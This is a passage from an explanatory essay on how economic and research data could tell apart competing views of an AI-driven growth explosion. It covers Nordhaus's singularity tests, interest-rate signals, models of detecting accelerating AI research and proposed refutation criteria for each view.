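AI can also check its own attempts in mathematics, so success there is weaker evidence about medicine, management or law. Even in mathematics, people may still come to understand what the machines have proved. Within days of the announcement, mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere began translating the 17 million lines into an argument that people can follow.

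## What observations would tell the views apart

The three views imply different predictions about the coming decade, and people can check most of these predictions as the years pass. Comparisons with handloom weavers and chess champions can't settle what AI will do next.

### Predictions for the decade to 2036

| | Acceleration view | Recurrence view | Levelling-off view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | World growth rises well above 3% a year and keeps rising | No prediction | World growth stays near 3% or falls |
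| AI research | Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last | No prediction | Each gain costs more, and doublings take longer |
| Forecasting | Forecasts fall short year after year, even when forecasters know the current pace | Forecasters adjust to the new pace | Forecasts that extend current trends prove too high |
| Human work | Machines take most existing jobs and most new ones | Some trades disappear, and the next generation finds other work | Jobs change slowly |
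| Evidence against the view | World growth is still about 3% in 2036, and doublings are no faster, after years in which AI did most AI research | Fewer than 60% of people aged 25 to 54 have jobs for five years running, while output keeps rising | World growth exceeds 10% for five years, or AI keeps speeding up on a fixed stock of computers |

The recurrence view predicts nothing about growth or AI research because it concerns how people react to technology. The limits in the last row are round numbers, and their exact values matter less than choosing them before the results are in. About 80% of Americans aged 25 to 54 have jobs now, so a fall to 60% would be far larger than the fall in any recent recession.

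Some outcomes would support two views at once. If growth stays at 3% and a few trades disappear, both the recurrence view and the levelling-off view will look right. If growth explodes and people still have plenty of work, the acceleration view will be right about technology and the recurrence view about jobs.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The usual threshold for "explosive" growth in world output is 30% a year, which Tom Davidson used in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. At that rate, output doubles every 2.6 years, compared with every 23 years at 3% growth.

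The economist William Nordhaus set a lower threshold of 20% and looked for signs that the United States was approaching it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final journal version 2021), he argues that cheap computing does not by itself speed up an economy, because people cannot eat electronic output and production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information. Growth speeds up only if information can easily replace other goods in what people buy, or other inputs in how firms produce.

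On the demand side, suppose computing gets cheaper much faster than haircuts. If people respond by spending a larger share of their income on computing, total growth rises towards the growth rate of the computing industry. If they buy only a little more computing and spend the savings on haircuts, the slower industry takes up more of the economy and total growth falls. Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest took a slightly shrinking share of spending, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Demand could not cause a singularity in any case, because the economy cannot keep growing faster than its fastest industry.

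On the supply side, Nordhaus divides the inputs to production into labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms switch to an input when it gets cheaper. Suppose the price of information capital halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use 2.4 times as much information capital per worker and spend 19% more on it relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use 1.7 times as much and spend 13% less on it relative to wages.

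With an elasticity above 1, information capital eventually becomes almost the only input that matters. Growth then follows a simple equation:

growth rate of output = h + s × (Y/K)

Here h is the yearly improvement in information capital, s is the share of output that people invest, Y is output and K is the stock of capital. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, grows at the rate h, so the growth rate of output keeps rising. If h is 10% and the second term starts at 5%, output grows 15% a year at first, about 24% after ten years and 47% after twenty. Growth is super-exponential but has no finite-time singularity.

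Nordhaus also simulated an economy with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes extreme after about 70 years. Workers' share of output shrinks, but output rises faster than their share falls, so an economic singularity would not have to make them poorer. By year 80, their wages are growing by 200% a year.

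He then compared the model's predictions with American data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | Peaked in the 1950s, and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Failed |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed |
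| Capital growing ever faster than output | Capital fell slowly relative to output after 1960 | Failed |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, though computers' own share had recently fallen | Passed |
| Hidden productivity gains in industries that use information technology | No broad acceleration | Failed |

Even the two tests that passed implied that rapid growth was many decades away. In the simulation, growth exceeds 20% a year once capital receives 80% of income. If capital's share keeps rising at its recent pace, the United States would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to become that dominant.

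These dates are the weakest part of the paper, because Nordhaus extends past trends at a steady pace to date an event he defines as an acceleration. A participant in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also objects that Nordhaus's data are fairly limited and short-term, and that his model makes strong assumptions. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, is harsher about the theory and counts four of the six predictions as rejected.

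The tests also miss the feedback most supporters of the acceleration view now expect. In Nordhaus's model, information capital improves at a constant rate, and AI does not raise that rate. AI research could speed up for years inside a few companies before capital's share of income changed much. Even a low elasticity may not rule out runaway growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that learn from data the economy produces, and finds that output can become infinite at a finite date even if capital and labour are poor substitutes at first.

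### The tests repeated in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. It drops the elasticity and the hidden productivity gains because they are hard to measure regularly. It also drops the ratio of capital to output, because economists disagree about which way it would move. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise as quality-adjusted capital accumulated, but the lab thinks it would eventually fall because each unit of capital would produce more. Either result can therefore seem to support a singularity.

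The lab added measures such as interest rates and electricity generation, bringing the total to 12 indicators. In July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and concluded that there was no decisive evidence. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income, and software and research as a share of business assets. Output growth and productivity growth were both neutral.

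The lab rates each indicator by fitting a trend to data up to 2019 and simulating what would have happened if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A value above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and a value above 80% to 95% of them counts as mild evidence. If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 indicators should reach at least "mild" by chance, and six did. However, an indicator can also score highly by continuing its old upward trend. Both strong indicators did this, so they show that the economy is still moving in the direction Nordhaus described but not that it has sped up.

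### Growth and jobs in 2025 and 2026

American output grew by roughly 2% in 2025. Output per hour of work rose by 2.9% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a note from the fund manager GSFM. That rate is good by recent standards, but it is similar to the boom of 1996 to 2004 and about a tenth of the threshold for explosive growth.

Some economists credit AI for the rise in US productivity growth. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), points out that information and communication companies produced more in the third quarter of 2025 with fewer employees. Others think the rise mostly reflects slower growth in hours worked. If output grows 2.5% a year, productivity grows about 1% when hours grow 1.5%, but 2.3% when hours grow only 0.2%. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading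 the Data* finds that, through 2025, annual growth in labour was about 1.3 percentage points lower than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. Firms also added capital more slowly, which is not what we would expect if they were rapidly replacing workers with machines.

AI's direct contribution to productivity was probably small in early 2025, because people used it for little of their work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the share of working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. If AI made those hours 30% more productive, the increase in use would have added about half a percentage point to productivity. Use has probably grown since, so productivity figures for 2026 and 2027 will be a better test.

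Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) finds only modest overall differences in employment between occupations more and less exposed to AI since the release of ChatGPT. But for workers aged 22 to 25, who held 7.4% of the jobs in its sample, employment trends differ noticeably with exposure. These differences are associated with uses of AI that automate tasks, not uses that assist workers. So far, these results fit the recurrence view's prediction of losses in particular groups, but all three views allow for a small early effect.

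### What interest rates can reveal

Growth figures only describe the past. In a 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) to find out what investors expect. As *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains, people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them later than now. More people then want to borrow and fewer want to lend, so interest rates rise. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save, so expecting either fast growth or extinction should raise rates.

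A standard textbook formula, with a term added for extinction, shows how large the effect could be:

real interest rate ≈ ρ + γg + x

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption per person, x is the yearly chance of extinction, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and x is zero, the rate is 3%. If growth is 30% instead, the rate is 31%. If growth stays at 2% but the yearly chance of extinction is 5%, the rate is 8%.

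If investors were sure that growth would jump to 30% in five years, a ten-year bond should pay an average of about 17% a year after inflation. No ten-year American government bond has come close to that since the late 1990s. When Chow and colleagues wrote their post, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly wrong. By July 2026, the ten-year rate had risen enough that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which had rated it neutral in an earlier version of its tracker, counted it as mild evidence. But government deficits and companies' borrowing to build data centres can also push rates up.

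The theory is also in dispute, and two models by the economist Caleb Maresca give opposite results for interest rates. In the first, from Maresca (2025), people compete for wealth because it will determine their share of an AI economy, and this pushes rates up well before any breakthrough. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes the second, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to near zero. Shares then pay over 20 percentage points a year more than safe loans, compared with 6 before. Safe rates can fall when growth is fast but risky, because people who fear ending up among the losers want safe savings.

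Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. If AI brings valuable new products, such as cures for ageing, a dollar may be worth more in the future than today, which is a reason to save. The argument that a risk of extinction would raise rates is also doubtful, because people who think they might survive would still have to plan on repaying their debts.

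Low real interest rates are therefore only weak evidence against an approaching explosion in growth. Real rates of 10% or more in many countries, without a financial crisis, would be much stronger evidence that investors expect something extraordinary, but would not show whether they expect prosperity or disaster.

### How early an explosion could be detected

Researchers inside AI companies could see an explosion sooner than investors or economists. Li and colleagues calculated how soon those researchers could detect it, using a version of the feedback model of AI research with a returns ratio of 1.39, in which ideas arrive at random times and each improves the software by the same percentage. The average wait between ideas stays the same if progress is steady and gets shorter after each idea if progress is accelerating.

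An observer watches a set number of ideas arrive, then decides once which kind of progress is under way. The table shows how many ideas the observer needs to keep the chance of either error to 5%, and how much time is then left before the formula reaches infinity.

| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision (months) | Average time left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
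| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

An observer can detect acceleration earlier when ideas are small, because there are more of them. The wait for any single idea varies so much that a few short waits could be luck. With ideas of 1% each, the observer has enough waits to be confident after 130 ideas, when progress is about 1.7 times as fast as at the start. If each idea is a doubling, progress is already 11 times as fast by the time the observer can be confident.

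Li and colleagues chose assumptions that make detection easy. The observer sees every idea the moment it arrives, knows the starting pace and knows exactly how much each idea would speed up the next. The acceleration begins on the first day, and no shortage of computers or other obstacle slows research. Real observers see papers and new AI models, not ideas, and don't know when an acceleration might start. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that an observer who didn't know the starting pace would need about 1.6 times as many ideas. But people inside a company could also use evidence that Li and colleagues leave out, such as how much work staff hand over to AI.

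Even perfect knowledge of the model would not give a precise date. With doublings, the formula reaches infinity between about 10 and 32 months after the start in 90% of cases. As the date approaches, the uncertainty shrinks in months but remains the same share of the time left. This limits how long people can wait before responding. To have a 95% chance of being ready in time, a response that takes a year has to start while AI still takes at least 5.6 months to double. The model starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so it would already be too late to get those odds.

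### Measuring the feedback directly

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose a test that companies could run on their own records. They define the strength of the feedback as

p = percentage change in the speed of progress / percentage change in capability

for small changes. This is the exponent r in the equation dA/dt = kA^r. For larger changes, analysts can compare logarithms. If capability doubles while the speed of progress rises 2.5-fold, p is log 2.5 / log 2, or 1.3. If the speed rises only 1.8-fold, p is 0.85. Analysts would repeat the calculation over a moving window of recent data. As with r, the dividing line for a finite-time singularity is 1, as long as outside resources do not grow without limit.

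The biggest problem is that p depends on the scale analysts choose. A quantity that grows exponentially has a p of 1, while its logarithm grows linearly and has a p of 0. Jafari and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that p does not depend on how analysts rescale the results of individual tests. Analysts would have to fix the scale before looking at the results. Small measurement errors also matter a great deal, because the test has to detect changes in the speed of progress, not just in its level.

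Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity, because what happens later could reverse the result. A p above 1 is still evidence of an explosion, especially if p is rising. He suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main stage of training and for later reinforcement learning. If a round of training shrank from six months to four and then to under three, the feedback loop would be speeding up. If rounds could not get shorter than three months, a singularity would be impossible for as long as that limit held.

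These reports would be more useful than another benchmark, because a company can measure a duration in days without deciding what intelligence is. Companies might define a "generation" in whatever way makes them look best, so regulators would need to set the definition.

### What would refute each view

The recurrence view can become impossible to refute. If a feared loss doesn't happen, supporters of the view can say the alarm was false. If it does happen, they can say that people adapted, or that the lost ability never mattered much, as many did after Deep Blue. If the result is unclear, they can say the doubt hasn't passed yet.

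Researchers could prevent this by fixing the rules first. They would choose technologies by how widely they spread, whether or not they caused alarm, for example all those that half of American households or firms adopted within thirty years. For each technology, they would search the same newspapers and count the articles that predicted a permanent loss of some human ability, role or power of foresight. Judges who had not seen the counts would then record what happened to the people affected and to the next generation, ten and thirty years later. The researchers would keep alarms that proved right, such as the weavers'. Küsters and Schneider have already counted economics articles, so part of this is feasible, but their count does not cover whether the fears came true.

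The rules also have to state what would end the pattern. Nordhaus gives a good candidate in his reply to an early reader who saw the singularity as just a continuation of past trends. When an aircraft goes from two pilots to one, each pilot's productivity doubles, but when it goes from one to none, there is no pilot left whose productivity could rise. People have so far stayed employed by moving to new tasks as machines took over old ones. They could no longer do this if machines learned the new tasks as fast as people invented them. Autor and colleagues' method could detect such a change. If the Census Bureau kept adding job titles between 2026 and 2040 but few people held them, the main mechanism behind past recoveries would have failed.

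The acceleration view has the same weakness when its supporters keep moving the date. Good's date has passed, and Vinge's deadline is 2030. Anyone who proposes a new date should explain why the old one was wrong and name a sign that should appear before the new one. Kurzweil has partly done this. In a passage from his 2024 book, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, he admits that productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s, when his theory implied that it should have risen. He calls this a puzzle, but a supporter who treats every such failure as a puzzle is no longer testing the theory.

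The feedback model illustrates a fair test. Using one published range for the returns ratio, Li and colleagues calculate an illustrative 74% chance that the ratio is above 1. If it is, the chance that an explosion takes more than ten years is about 7%. Ten years of fully automated AI research without an explosion should therefore lower the probability that the ratio is above 1 from 74% to about 18%. The ten years would start when AI did all the research, so supporters would have to say in advance how they would recognize that point.

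The levelling-off view is the hardest to disprove, because all growth in the physical world stops eventually. It can be tested only when its supporters give a ceiling or a date, as Modis did for microchips and internet use. For AI, they could use a score of 166 on Epoch AI's index, the low end of the range that the index's trend implies for the start of 2027. If no model had reached 166 by the middle of that year, it would be early evidence that progress was slowing.
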